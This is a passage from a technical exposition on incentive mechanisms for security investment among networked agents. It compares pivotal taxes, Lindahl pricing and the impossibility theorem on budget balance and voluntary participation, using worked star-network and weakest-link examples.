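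The proof of honesty requires k_i to be independent of agent i's report. Clarke's term meets this requirement because it uses only the other agents' costs. The security version does not meet it if the designer must rely on reports, because the exit equilibrium x̂^i includes the investment agent i would choose after leaving, which depends on its own cost function. Naghizadeh and Liu avoid this problem by assuming full information, so the second sum is a known number that no agent can influence. The analysis below, for a designer who must ask agents for their costs, is inferred from their formula.

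Suppose the root's unit cost of investment is 0.100, as before, but it reports 0.101. A root with a cost of 0.101 would invest only 2.293 after leaving, slightly less than the 2.303 that each leaf wants. The leaves would make up the difference, and the root would then cut its investment to zero, as in the unregulated game. The root-only exit equilibrium therefore no longer exists, and the designer has to use the one in which every leaf protects itself. The payment to the root rises from 0.81 to 2.881, while its prescribed investment falls only from 4.605 to 4.595, so the root gains about 2.07 by overstating its cost by 1%.

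The designer can restore honesty by replacing the exit equilibrium with the lowest cost the others could reach if agent i invested nothing. This amount doesn't depend on anything agent i reports, so the original proof applies again. Agent i will still participate, because the others can do no better when agent i invests nothing than when it invests something, and agent i therefore receives at least as much as under the exit version. But the designer has to fund any increase in payments. In the star, a departing leaf invests nothing anyway, so its tax stays at 0.0005. An honest root receives 2.882, and the deficit rises from 0.805 to 2.878.

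### Why no choice of the free term balances the budget in general

Although k_i can be any function of the others' reports, in general no choice of k_i makes the transfers sum to zero. Green and Laffont proved this, as did Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker in separate work. The result concerns exact balance and holds even if nobody is free to leave.

The reason becomes visible when the transfers are added up. Each agent's cost enters the transfers of the N − 1 other agents. If C is the lowest total cost, given everyone's reports, then

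Σ t_i = (N − 1)C − Σ k_i

For this to be zero whatever the agents report, (N − 1)C must equal a sum of N terms, each of which leaves out one agent's report. That is possible only if no part of C depends on all N reports at once.

Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, express this requirement as an exact condition on derivatives. They show that the condition fails with two agents whenever each agent's report can affect the decision, but can hold with three or more. Suppose that agent i values an amount K of a public good at θ_i K − K²/2, where only agent i knows θ_i. The best K is the average of the θs, and the total value is (θ_1 + … + θ_N)²/2N. When expanded, the total value contains only squares and products of two θs. With three agents, the product θ_1θ_2 does not involve agent 3, so it can go into k_3. With only two agents, the product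 involves both of them, so it cannot go into k_1 or k_2. Laffont and Maskin tested several other families of values, found that balance failed in each, and conjectured that the quadratic case is the only nontrivial exception.

The star is not an exception. Suppose each agent privately knows the size of its possible loss, v_i, which was 1 for everybody in the original example. At the optimum only the root invests, and the total cost is

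C = c + c ln((v_1 + … + v_N)/c)

The logarithm of a sum cannot be written as a sum of terms that each leave out one agent's report, so no Groves transfers will balance for every set of losses the agents might report.

Looking beyond the Groves family does not help either, because Green and Laffont also proved that every efficient scheme in which honesty is a dominant strategy is a Groves scheme, provided that agents' preferences are unrestricted. Holmstrom (1979) extended this to narrower sets of preferences that are "smoothly connected", which roughly means that any preference in the set can change gradually into any other. A designer who insists on exact balance must therefore accept either some inefficiency or a weaker guarantee of honesty.

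The loss of efficiency can be small when the imbalance is a surplus. Mishra and Sharma (2018), in *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, consider a group that must give a single object to one of its members. Green and Laffont's method picks one agent at random, holds a Vickrey auction among the others, and gives the proceeds to the agent left out. The budget balances, and the agent who values the object most receives it with probability 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of agents. Mishra and Sharma design a balanced mechanism that raises this probability above 99% for groups of 14 or more. Both methods have auction revenue to distribute, whereas the pivotal taxes in the star leave a deficit of 0.805, which an agent free to refuse would not agree to cover.

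## Balanced payments through personal prices

The pivotal mechanism runs a deficit of 0.805 in the star because it pays the root for all the protection the leaves get from the root's investment but collects almost nothing from the leaves. In 1919 the economist Erik Lindahl described a way to avoid such deficits. Each agent pays for the investments that protect it, at a price equal to its marginal benefit, and the money goes to the investors. The transfers therefore always sum to zero.

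### A separate price for every agent

In an ordinary market, all buyers face the same price and choose different quantities. A public good comes in one quantity for everybody, so Lindahl let the price differ from one agent to the next. Let p_ij be the price that agent i pays per unit of agent j's investment. The Lindahl price is

p_ij = −∂f_i/∂x_j for j ≠ i, with the derivative taken at x*,

which is the amount that the last unit of x_j takes off agent i's expected loss. For each unit it invests, agent j collects these prices from all the others. Its own price p_jj is therefore minus their sum, so that the prices attached to each investment add up to zero.

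Under Lindahl's scheme, agent j collects an amount equal to Pigou's subsidy s_j for each unit it invests, so it has the same incentive to invest efficiently as under Pigou's. Lindahl's scheme also specifies who pays the subsidy. In the star, each of the nine leaves pays 0.01 per unit of the root's investment, so the root receives 0.09 per unit.

Suppose each agent could choose every agent's investment, including its own, at these prices. Agent i would choose the investments x that minimise g_i(x) + Σ_j p_ij x_j. With convex costs, that choice is x* for every agent, so all agents want the same amount of protection at the prices they face.

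Elliott and Golub (2018), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, credit Kenneth Arrow with the general form of this idea, that an externality is a missing market. If each agent's effect on each other agent were a separate good with its own price, trade would lead to an efficient outcome. They also note Paul Samuelson's objection that competition does not set these prices. Leaf 4 is the only possible buyer of the protection the root gives it. If leaf 4 reports half its true stake, it roughly halves its price and hardly changes the root's investment.

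### A game that finds the prices

A designer who does not know the agents' costs therefore needs rules under which an agent cannot lower its own price. In 1977, Groves and John Ledyard introduced a game with a balanced budget and efficient equilibria, but it could leave some agents worse off than with no public good. In 1979, Hurwicz designed a game whose equilibria are Lindahl outcomes, and Walker published a simpler one in 1981. Sharma and Teneketzis extended Hurwicz's game to networks. Naghizadeh and Liu adapted the version below for security.

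The agents are arranged in a circle, so that agent 1 follows agent N. Each agent i sends the designer two lists of N numbers. In the first, agent i proposes an investment y_ij for every agent j, including itself. In the second, it proposes a price q_ij, zero or more, for every agent j's investment.

The designer sets each investment at the average of the proposals for it:

x_j = (y_1j + y_2j + … + y_Nj)/N

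Agent i's tax is

t_i = Σ_j (q_{i+1,j} − q_{i+2,j}) x_j + Σ_j q_ij (y_ij − y_{i+1,j})² − Σ_j q_{i+1,j} (y_{i+1,j} − y_{i+2,j})²

The first sum charges agent i for every investment. The agent's price for x_j is the difference between the prices that the next two agents in the circle proposed. The second sum penalizes agent i for disagreeing with the next agent about investments, with a weight determined by agent i's own price proposals. The last sum gives agent i the penalty that the next agent pays.

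The taxes sum to zero for any set of messages, in or out of equilibrium. Each price proposal q_ij appears in one agent's tax with a plus sign and in another's with a minus sign, both multiplied by the same x_j. Each penalty charged to one agent is refunded to the agent before it.

Agent i's price depends only on what agents i+1 and i+2 propose, so no agent sets its own price. This requires at least three agents, because with two, agent i+2 would be agent i itself.

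To meet that requirement, Sharma and Teneketzis assume that every investment affects at least three agents. They need this assumption because, in their game, only the agents that an investment affects send proposals about it, which keeps messages short in a large network. Their game does not cover the star, where a leaf's investment affects only the leaf and the root. Naghizadeh and Liu ask every agent about every investment, which avoids the problem but requires 20 numbers from each of the ten agents.

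### Why every equilibrium is efficient

An agent's price proposals affect its own bill only through its penalty. If agent i disagrees with the next agent about some investment, it can escape the penalty by proposing a price of zero for that investment. In equilibrium, every penalty is therefore zero, and so is every refund. What remains is a plain bill at personal prices:

t_i = Σ_j p_ij x_j, where p_ij = q_{i+1,j} − q_{i+2,j}

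Nobody pays the penalty in equilibrium, but without it an agent could propose any prices it liked at no risk to itself, since those prices would appear only in other agents' taxes.

By changing its investment proposals, a single agent can move the averages to any list it wants, and by proposing zero prices it can do so without a penalty. At an equilibrium x*, no agent wants to do this. For any other list x, then,

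g_i(x*) + Σ_j p_ij x*_j ≤ g_i(x) + Σ_j p_ij x_j

Now add up these inequalities for all the agents. The prices for each investment sum to zero across agents, so the price terms vanish from both sides, which leaves

Σ g_i(x*) ≤ Σ g_i(x)

The equilibrium investments therefore have the lowest possible total cost. Sharma and Teneketzis also prove the converse, that each optimal list is the outcome of some equilibrium of their game.

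In one equilibrium of the star, all ten agents propose an investment of 4.605 for the root, agent 1, and zero for each leaf. For the root's investment, agent 2 proposes a price of zero, agent 3 proposes 0.09, agent 4 proposes 0.08, and so on down to 0.02 from agent 10 and 0.01 from the root. Each leaf's price is then 0.01, the next agent's proposal minus the proposal of the agent after that. The root's price is 0 − 0.09 = −0.09, which is a subsidy.

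The designer can run this game without knowing anyone's costs, but the agents still have to find the equilibrium. When they all agree on the investments, an agent's price proposal doesn't affect what that agent pays, so agent 3 loses nothing by proposing 0.08 instead of 0.09. That change would reduce leaf 2's price to zero and the root's subsidy to 0.08. Those two agents would then no longer want the same investment, but agent 3's own bill would give it no reason to return to 0.09.

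Sharma and Teneketzis interpret an equilibrium as the point where some unspecified exchange of messages settles, and they leave open how to design an exchange that reliably reaches that point. Their agents have no beliefs about one another's costs. Other balanced schemes rely on such beliefs, and under those schemes honest reporting is best only on average.

### Lindahl taxes in the star

Each personal price equals a marginal benefit, so Naghizadeh and Liu can write the equilibrium tax in terms of the cost functions:

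t_i = −Σ_j x*_j ∂f_i/∂x_j − x*_i h_i′(x*_i)

The first term charges agent i for the marginal benefit it gets from every investment, including its own. The last term reimburses the agent for its own investment at marginal cost.

In the star, only the root invests, and one more unit of investment would save each of the ten agents 0.01. Each leaf therefore pays 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046. The root owes the same 0.046 for its own protection but gets back the 0.461 it spent, so it receives a net 0.414. After these transfers, each agent's cost is 0.056, a tenth of the total.

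| Situation | Root's cost | Each leaf's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum with Lindahl taxes | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Unregulated, only the root invests | 0.330 | 0.100 |
| Unregulated, only the leaves invest | 0.000 | 0.330 |
| Nobody invests | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The agent leaves alone | 0.330 | 0.011 |

Every agent is better off under the scheme than in the root-only equilibrium, and the scheme is efficient and needs no outside money. But a leaf that opts out alone has a cost of only 0.011, which is 0.045 less than if it joined, so every leaf would rather opt out while everyone else stays in.

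The Lindahl tax on a leaf is 41 times the 0.0011 that the leaf would pay to stay in the scheme. In a star with N agents and unit cost c, this ratio is (N − 1) ln(N/c), which is 684 when N = 100 and c = 0.1. The tax charges a leaf for every unit that the root invests, but if the leaf left, it would lose only a small part of that investment. Saijo and Yamato proved that this difficulty is general for non-excludable goods.

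### What the prices guarantee

Sharma and Teneketzis prove that no agent does worse in equilibrium than if nobody invested and nobody paid. Each agent could have moved the averages to bring every investment to zero, where its tax would also be zero, so it must like the equilibrium at least as much.

The same reasoning gives a stronger guarantee in a security game. An agent could also have proposed that the others invest nothing and that it invest whatever amount is best for itself. It would then owe nothing for the others' investments and would still collect any subsidy on its own. So its equilibrium bill cannot exceed the cost of protecting itself without help, which is 0.330 in the star.

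Personal prices can leave an agent worse off than in the unregulated equilibrium. If the leaves did all the investing before the scheme, the root got its protection free and had a cost of almost zero. Under Lindahl taxes, the root must pay for that protection, and its cost rises to 0.056.

Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026), in *When Do Markets Work?*, find the same effect in markets where one person's consumption affects others. In their model, people trade several goods, each with its own network of influence. Lindahl prices make the outcome efficient, but they can hurt people in highly central positions, who previously received large benefits from others for free.

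The prices also do not always reward an agent for finding a cheaper way to produce protection. Jain (2017) concludes that Lindahl outcomes do not, in general, give agents the right incentive to invest in the technology behind a public good. In the star, for example, if the root cut its unit cost from 0.10 to 0.09, the group's total cost would fall by 0.047. The new Lindahl taxes would again divide the total equally, so the root would keep only a tenth of the saving, or 0.0047, and would turn down any improvement that cost it more than that.

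### Contributions and network position

Elliott and Golub study Lindahl outcomes among agents who compensate each other with effort. In their example, three towns each cut pollution that wind or water would carry to the others. Raising its own effort a_i always makes an agent worse off by itself. In the benefits matrix B, entry B_ij is how much of its own effort agent i would give for one more unit of agent j's.

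If every agent is making some effort, the outcome is efficient exactly when the largest eigenvalue of B is 1. If the eigenvalue is above 1, the agents could all gain by each working a little harder, and if it is below 1, they would all gain from doing less.

Elliott and Golub then prove that an outcome other than complete inactivity is a Lindahl outcome exactly when

a_i = Σ_j B_ij a_j for every agent i

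This equation defines eigenvector centrality, which ranks an agent highly if it has strong links to other highly ranked agents. Here the links measure benefits received, so an agent works hard in a Lindahl outcome if it gains a lot, at the margin, from others who work hard.

For instance, suppose agent 1 values agent 2's effort at 3 ln a_2, agent 2 values agent 1's effort at 2 ln a_1, and each unit of effort costs 1. Without monetary payments, the Lindahl outcome is a_1 = 3 and a_2 = 2, so the agent with more to gain works harder. If the agents can pay each other in money, the Lindahl outcome is a_1 = 2 and a_2 = 3, and agent 1 makes a net payment of 1. Agent 1 bears a total burden of 3 in both cases, but with money, the group gets more effort from the agent whose effort is worth more.

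Without money, the agents also need to be able to return favours. In one of Elliott and Golub's examples, agent 3 can help agents 1 and 2 a great deal, and agent 1 can help agent 2, but the recipients cannot help in return. Agent 4 exchanges small benefits with all three. It gives the least, but it is the only agent whose removal would make every agreement impossible, because every cycle of favours passes through it. With money, a leaf can pay the root instead of returning a favour, so a scheme for the star can have the root do all the investing.

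Lindahl outcomes also resist breakaway groups, in a limited sense. In a 2021 summary of their work, Elliott and Golub show that no group can make all its members better off by leaving if everyone left behind then makes no effort. In their model, zero effort is each remaining agent's best choice if it acts alone. But the agents left behind in the star would do better to keep cooperating, and a leaf that expects this has good reason to leave.

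### Steering agents to the optimum

The message game does not specify how agents reach an equilibrium. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question for a regulator who knows the agents' payoff functions but not how quickly they react. Each agent continually adjusts its choice in the direction that raises its own payoff. The regulator changes those payoffs with taxes and subsidies that sum to zero at every moment.

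Each agent's incentive has three parts. A linear part moves the equilibrium to the regulator's target. A quadratic part, based on the distance from the target, makes the agents' adjustments converge when they otherwise might not. The third part is a transfer that doesn't depend on the agent's own choice and ensures that no agent is worse off once they reach the target. Yan and colleagues prove that, with three or more agents and suitable conditions on the curvature of payoffs, the agents reach the target from any starting point. An agent may still do worse for a while on the way.

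The transfer formula is general. If the target is x* and the baseline is the unregulated equilibrium x̄, a balanced scheme leaves no agent worse off than the baseline exactly when

t_i = g_i(x̄) − g_i(x*) − η_i [Σ_j g_j(x̄) − Σ_j g_j(x*)]

for some shares η_i that are zero or more and sum to 1. Each agent gets its baseline cost back, less a share of the group's saving. In the star, the saving over the root-only equilibrium is 0.670. With equal shares, each leaf pays 0.023, half its Lindahl tax, and the root receives 0.207. Even if the leaves kept the entire saving, each would still pay 0.016, about fourteen times what it would pay to avoid exit.

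A regulator that cares about some agents more than others may choose a target that maximises a weighted sum of payoffs. Yan and colleagues found that very unequal weights can move the target so far from the choices with the highest total payoff that the group gains nothing over the baseline, and no agent, including the favoured one, can do better than before. They call this the agent priority paradox. The weights apply to payoffs before transfers, so a regulator free to choose the shares could favour an agent with less loss of total payoff by keeping the weights equal and giving that agent a larger η_i.

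Their largest example is a network of 86 firms with research partnerships, in which each firm's production costs fall as its partners produce more. In a simulation with randomly chosen weights, the firms converged to the target, the transfers summed to zero throughout, and every firm finished with a higher payoff than in the unregulated equilibrium. Without the transfers, some firms, such as numbers 33 and 66, would have done worse than in that equilibrium, but taxes on other firms made up their losses.

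Yan and colleagues derive a test for which firms will need compensation when the target maximises the total payoff and links between firms have only weak effects. A firm loses before transfers if the square of its number of partners is more than twice the sum of its partners' numbers of partners. Six central firms in the network meet this condition. The central firm in a star with nine outer firms also meets it, since 9² = 81 is more than 2 × 9 = 18. The firm that most needs payment is again one with many partners that have few partners of their own.

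Yan and colleagues justify the guarantee against loss by arguing that companies may leave the market if regulation lowers their payoffs. A firm could also refuse the scheme but stay in the market, where its costs would still fall as its partners expanded. Yan and colleagues' definition lets the regulator pick a different baseline, but it must be a single list of choices for all the agents. That list would differ depending on which agent left the scheme, so the guarantee does not cover a firm that stays outside while the other 85 remain.

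## Why no scheme works in every security game

In the star, the pivotal mechanism keeps all ten agents in but runs a deficit of 0.805, while Lindahl taxes balance exactly but give every leaf an incentive to opt out. In *Budget balance or voluntary participation?* (2014), Naghizadeh and Liu proved that no scheme can avoid both problems in every security game. In their 2013 paper, they had set this question aside by assuming that something outside the scheme secured participation. For example, a government might require membership of anyone doing business with it, or members might get a discount on some product. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* gives the proof in more detail, and *Exit equilibrium* (2016) returns to participation.

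### What the theorem states

No tax scheme can guarantee all three of these conditions in every security game: the agents invest x*, each agent does at least as well in the scheme as in the exit equilibrium after it leaves, and the transfers sum to zero or more.

Here, a security game is any game that fits the investment model and whose agents know each other's cost functions. A tax scheme is any set of rules that ends with each member paying some amount t_i. The proof uses only these final amounts, so it covers every such scheme, including message games, auctions and negotiated contracts.

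Naghizadeh and Liu call a scheme reliable if it guarantees all three properties for every network and every set of costs. The theorem shows that no scheme is reliable, and one game in which every scheme fails is enough to prove it. There may therefore still be many games in which some scheme succeeds.

In the games used to prove the impossibility result, even a designer who knew every detail of the star network, and wrote a scheme for that star alone, would fail, because the most that the agents will pay adds up to less than zero. The result is presented as a limit on designers who lack prior knowledge of the network and the agents' preferences, which understates it for these games.

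### The star with any number of agents

Take a star with N agents, the risk function exp(−z) and a unit cost c below 1. At the optimum, the root invests until exp(−x_1) = c/N. If the root leaves and protects itself, it stops at exp(−x_1) = c. If a leaf leaves, the members have one agent fewer to consider, and the root stops at exp(−x_1) = c/(N − 1). Subtracting each agent's cost at the optimum from its cost after leaving gives the caps:

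root: c − c/N − c ln N

each leaf: c/(N − 1) − c/N = c/(N(N − 1))

In the root's cap, c − c/N is the extra risk it would bear outside, and c ln N is what it would save on investment. The N − 1 leaves will together pay c/N, which cancels the same term in the root's cap. The sum is therefore

c(1 − ln N)

This is negative whenever N exceeds e (about 2.718), so every star with three or more agents needs outside money. The unit cost affects only the size of the shortfall.

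In the ten-agent star, the shortfall arises because no leaf will pay for investment that the others would buy without it. The root invests 2.303 units on its own, 4.500 if one leaf opts out and 4.605 at the optimum. A leaf that opts out therefore loses only the last 0.105 units, and it will pay nothing towards the 2.197 units before them. Those 2.197 units cost 0.220 and save the root 0.089, which leaves 0.131 that nobody will cover. The last 0.105 units cost 0.0105 and are worth 0.0111 to the ten agents together, and this small surplus reduces the shortfall to 0.130.

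A star could therefore pass the test if its risk function made the extra investment worthwhile only when every leaf joined. A single refusal would then cancel all of that investment, so each leaf would pay up to what the whole of it is worth to that leaf. Naghizadeh and Liu claim only that the sum of the caps can be negative, and they name two risk functions for which it is.

The other one is 1/z, which falls much more slowly than exp(−z) at high levels of investment. The root now invests √(N/c) at the optimum, 1/√c if it leaves, and √((N − 1)/c) if a leaf leaves. The same subtraction gives a sum of

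√c (2 − 2√N + √(N − 1))

This is 0.17√c for two agents, −0.05√c for three and −1.32√c for ten. With c = 0.1, the ten-agent shortfall is 0.419, about three times the figure for exponential risk. Total cost at the optimum is also higher, at 2.0, so the shortfall is a little over a fifth of total cost in both cases.

Strictly speaking, the model does not allow 1/z, because this risk is infinite when nobody invests. The function 1/(1 + z) avoids the problem and gives the same sum if c is below 1. The root's investment is one unit lower in each of the three situations, so the differences between them do not change.

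### Other exit equilibria in the star

With ten agents, the shortfall was larger in the exit equilibrium where the root leaves and only the leaves invest. The same holds for any number of agents and any risk function, because each leaf then buys as much protection as the root would have bought for itself, and the root gets all of it for free. With exponential risk, the caps now sum to

c^(N−1) − c ln(N/c)

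When a leaf in a star of four or more agents opts out, there is only one exit equilibrium. At least two leaves remain with the root, so the members do better by putting every unit into the root, which protects them all.

A star of three agents differs from larger stars because, after one leaf exits, the root and the other leaf protect the same two members, so it makes no difference to them which one invests. If the remaining leaf invests, the departed leaf gets no protection from it and would pay a good deal to return, which can make the sum of the caps positive. The result for three agents therefore depends on the root investing. With four or more agents, the scheme fails in every exit equilibrium, and one such game is enough to prove the theorem.

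### A smoothed weakest-link game

A security game can have no workable scheme even without a hub like the star's, on which everybody depends. In Naghizadeh and Liu's other family of counterexamples, all N agents are identical and an attacker gets in through the least protected one, so each agent's risk is roughly exp(−min x_j).

Their model needs a smooth risk function, and a minimum has a kink. They replace the minimum with

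−(1/ρ) ln Σ_j exp(−ρ x_j)

where ρ is a positive constant that sets the sharpness of the approximation. The larger ρ is, the closer the expression comes to the true minimum. Agent i's cost becomes

g_i = S^(1/ρ) + c x_i, where S = Σ_j exp(−ρ x_j)

At the optimum, all the agents invest the same amount, and setting the derivative of total cost to zero gives each of them an expected loss of exactly c. The investment that achieves this is

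x* = ln(1/c) + (1/ρ) ln N

Now suppose agent i leaves. It invests until its own marginal saving equals the unit cost:

exp(−ρ x̂_i) S^(1/ρ − 1) = c

The N − 1 members count the savings of all the members, so for each of them

(N − 1) exp(−ρ x̂_j) S^(1/ρ − 1) = c

Comparing the two conditions shows that the departed agent contributes as much to S as all the members put together. S is therefore twice the departed agent's own term, and multiplying its condition by two gives S^(1/ρ) = 2c. Everyone's expected loss is now 2c, however many agents there are. The departed agent invests

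x̂_i = ln(1/c) − (1 − 1/ρ) ln 2

Joining thus reduces an agent's expected loss from 2c to c, but obliges it to invest ln 2 + (1/ρ) ln(N/2) more than it would outside. Its cap is the difference between the saving and the extra spending:

c(1 + (1/ρ) ln(2^(1−ρ)/N)) = c(1 − ln 2 − (1/ρ) ln(N/2))

All the agents have the same cap, so the sum is negative exactly when

N > e^ρ 2^(1−ρ)

For any fixed ρ, a large enough group crosses this threshold, because the reduction in risk from joining stays at c while the extra investment grows with the logarithm of N. With ρ = 5, the threshold is 9.3. Ten agents with a unit cost of 0.1 would each bear a cost of 0.376 inside the scheme before tax and 0.375 outside it. Each therefore needs a small payment to stay, and no member is willing to fund these payments.

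Naghizadeh and Liu add in a footnote that the Lindahl mechanism satisfies all three demands at or below the threshold. The agents are identical, so their Lindahl taxes are zero and each invests x*. The pivotal mechanism runs a deficit on both sides of the threshold.

### Where the weakest-link failure comes from

Naghizadeh and Liu hold ρ fixed and let the number of agents grow. They do not examine the opposite case, in which N stays fixed and ρ grows until the approximation becomes exact, but the answer follows from their formula. The term (1/ρ) ln(N/2) vanishes, and the cap tends to

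c(1 − ln 2), or about 0.307c

This is positive, so each agent would pay to belong.

| Sharpness ρ | Smallest group for which every scheme fails | Cap per agent, ten agents, c = 0.1 | Smoothed risk divided by exact risk, ten equal investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.1303 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.0498 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.0015 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 44 | +0.0146 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 926 | +0.0226 | 1.12 |
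| Limit | None | +0.0307 | 1.00 |

The last column measures the approximation error. If every agent invests x, the exact weakest-link risk is exp(−x), but the smoothed version is N^(1/ρ) times as large. Rearranging the threshold shows that the cap can be negative only if this factor is greater than (e/2) × 2^(1/ρ), which is always more than e/2, or about 1.36. So the smoothed function overstates the weakest-link risk at the optimum by more than about 36% in every game of this family where the schemes fail.

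We can also check the exact game, in which risk is exp(−min x_j). Suppose one agent leaves. Nobody gains by investing more than the lowest of the others, so any common level m between zero and ln(1/c) is an exit equilibrium. The departed agent's cost is then exp(−m) + cm, which is never below its cost at the optimum, where m = ln(1/c). All the caps are therefore zero or positive, and a scheme with no taxes meets the three demands. This agrees with Varian's finding that identical agents with weakest-link protection face a coordination problem.

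The smoothed game still satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so it remains a valid counterexample. But the failure arises because smoothing makes each extra agent raise everyone's risk, even if that agent is as well protected as the rest. A large network may well have this feature, since an attacker with more machines to try has more chances of success. Strict weakest-link games lack it because protection depends only on the weakest member, so the theorem gives no reason to think that such games among identical agents are hard to fix with voluntary schemes.

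### What the theorem leaves open

A group with outside money can get around the theorem, sometimes cheaply. In the ten-agent star, the smallest sufficient subsidy is 0.130, and it saves 0.670 compared with the root-only equilibrium. With a hundred agents, a subsidy of 0.361 saves 9.44. A government that can compel membership needs no subsidy, because Lindahl taxes already balance.

The theorem also does not cover schemes that fall short of the optimum. Suppose the root of the ten-agent star makes an agreement with one leaf, and the root-only equilibrium returns if either withdraws. Their combined cost is lowest when the root invests ln 20, or 2.996. After allowing for its lower risk, the root's cost is 0.019 higher than without the agreement, while the leaf saves 0.050, so both gain if the leaf pays the root an amount between the two. The other eight leaves pay nothing. Total cost falls from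 1.230 to 0.800 with no outside money, a reduction equal to 64% of the largest possible saving.

Even for an efficient scheme, changing the assumption about what happens after a departure can reverse the result. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) judges a departure by what the departing agents could achieve as a coalition of their own. Under that rule the cost-sharing game is convex, so the total cost can be divided in a way that gives no group a reason to leave. In the star, ten agents that each had to protect themselves without help would bear 3.30 in total, almost six times the total at the optimum, so they would pay far more than the scheme needs. Like other baselines that treat outsiders as absent, this one is too favourable to the scheme if a departed leaf stays connected to the root.

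The outcome can also depend on whether agents outside the scheme can produce the good. Saijo and Yamato's related impossibility theorem for non-excludable goods assumes that they can, as *Wireless Power Transfer with Information Asymmetry* (2019) points out. In that paper, users depend on a transmitter for their power, and an efficient, balanced scheme can give every participant a payoff of at least zero. Firms investing in their own security are seldom in this position, since each can keep investing after leaving the scheme.

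Agents might also help each other directly instead of paying taxes. In *Resource Pooling for Shared Fate*, Khalili, Zhang and Liu (2020) model agents who can invest in each other's security as well as their own. They prove that no agent gains by being the only one to withdraw, and that the total effort spent on each agent's security reaches the level that was optimal without pooling. Total welfare is higher than at that optimum.

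The extra welfare comes from the assumption that the cost of effort rises with its square. Suppose each of two agents gets a benefit of e from its own effort e, plus half the product of the two efforts, at a cost of e². Without pooling, the optimal effort is 1 each, which costs each agent 1. With pooling, each agent contributes 0.75 to its own security and 0.25 to the other's. Both still receive a total effort of 1, but each pays only 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, because two small contributions cost less than one large one.

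In the star, every unit of investment costs the same, and pooling would achieve nothing. Once the root's investment reaches 2.303, another unit would cost a leaf 0.1 but save it less than that, so no leaf would buy one. Khalili and colleagues also assume that an agent that puts no effort into its own security gets no benefit from its neighbours' security, whereas a leaf in the star can rely entirely on the root.

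The theorem leaves the most room for a working scheme when the designer knows which game the agents are playing. For games in which the agents' efforts add together, Naghizadeh and Liu found several sets of conditions under which one or both of their mechanisms meet all three requirements. They left a complete account of such games to future work.

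## Which security games allow efficiency, participation and balance together

Every scheme fails in the star, but some networks that spread the work more evenly pass the test. To find out which, Naghizadeh and Liu used a weighted total-effort model, in which agent i's cost is

g_i(x) = exp(−Σ_j a_ij x_j) + c x_i

The weight a_ij measures how much a unit of agent j's investment protects agent i. In games with these weights, one agent's effort can substitute for another's, as Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) note in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*.

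In the simplest version, each agent's investment protects that agent with weight a, which Naghizadeh and Liu call self-dependence, and every other agent with weight 1. A firewall would have a high a, while a filter on outgoing mail would have an a below 1 because it helps the recipients more than the sender. The cost c is always less than a, so that somebody finds it worthwhile to invest.

At the optimum every agent invests the same amount and bears a cost of

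(c/(a + N − 1)) × (1 + ln((a + N − 1)/c))

As in the smoothed weakest-link game, the agents are identical, so their Lindahl taxes are zero. If they also have the same exit cost, they have the same cap. If an agent would leave the Lindahl scheme, that cap is negative, so every efficient scheme needs outside money.

### Agents that depend mainly on themselves

With three agents, a = 2 and c = 0.05, each agent invests 1.096 at the optimum and bears a cost of 0.0673. If one leaves the scheme, it cuts its investment to 0.719. The other two lose some of the protection it gave them, so they each raise their investment to 1.125. The leaver's cost falls to 0.0610, so it is better off leaving.

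The pivotal mechanism keeps all three agents in, but only by paying each of them. If one agent left, the cost to each of the other two would rise from 0.0673 to 0.0729, so each agent receives 0.0113 for staying. These payments create a deficit of 0.034.

Naghizadeh and Liu proved that both failures occur for every a above 1, whatever the group size and the cost of investment. The leaver may stop investing altogether, which happens when

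(1 + (N − 2)/a)^(N−1) > (a/c)^(a−1)

For example, when a = 6 and c = 1, a leaver keeps investing in groups of up to ten but stops in groups of eleven or more, because the others protect it enough. It prefers to leave in either case.

The failure becomes milder as self-dependence rises. The table follows from their formulas for three agents and c = 0.05, with all amounts in thousandths:

| Self-dependence a | Fall in total cost from reaching the optimum | Smallest outside subsidy that keeps everyone in | Pivotal deficit |
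|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 18.9 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.59 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

At a = 10 the schemes almost work, but they have little to improve because agents that depend little on each other already invest close to the optimum. Naghizadeh and Liu found the same pattern in simulations where they lowered the cost of investment, raised self-dependence or changed the size of the group. The price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the unregulated equilibrium divided by the total cost at the optimum, fell whenever the pivotal deficit and the loss from joining the Lindahl scheme shrank. They concluded that a scheme needs the most outside money or the strongest extra incentives to join where it would do the most good.

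### Agents that depend mainly on each other

When a is below 1, an agent that has to protect itself does it badly, and the prospect can be enough to keep it in the scheme. But a leaver does not always have to protect itself. With three agents, a = 0.5 and c = 0.05, each agent's cost at the optimum is 0.098 before tax, and one agent's departure can lead to any of three exit equilibria:

| After one agent leaves | Leaver invests | Each other agent invests | Leaver's cost | Pivotal tax per agent |
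|---|---|---|---|---|
| The others carry on | 0 | 2.267 | 0.011 | −0.097 |
| Both sides invest | 2.679 | 0.482 | 0.234 | +0.082 |
| The others stop | 4.605 | 0 | 0.330 | +0.176 |

If the others continue without it, an agent that leaves gets its protection for free and is better off outside. The Lindahl scheme loses members, and the pivotal mechanism runs a deficit of 0.291.

If the others stop investing, the leaver has to buy 4.605 units, about three times what it would invest inside the scheme, and still faces ten times the risk that the others do. It would rather stay, so the Lindahl scheme keeps everyone in without taxes. Under the pivotal mechanism, a departing agent would invest so much that the other two would be better off without it in the scheme. Each agent therefore pays a tax of 0.176, so the mechanism runs a surplus, and each is still better off than outside. Both schemes also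 succeed in the equilibrium where the leaver and the others all invest.

These successes are exceptions to the pattern that schemes work only where they are hardly needed. If all three agents invest equally in the unregulated equilibrium, each has a cost of 0.146, and the optimum cuts that cost by a third. Naghizadeh and Liu describe the arrangement as an exchange of favours. Each agent depends mainly on the others' investments and agrees to invest more if the others do too.

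The equilibrium in which the others carry on exists for every a below 1. The two favourable ones exist only if

(1 + (N − 2)/a)^a < (a/c)^(1−a)

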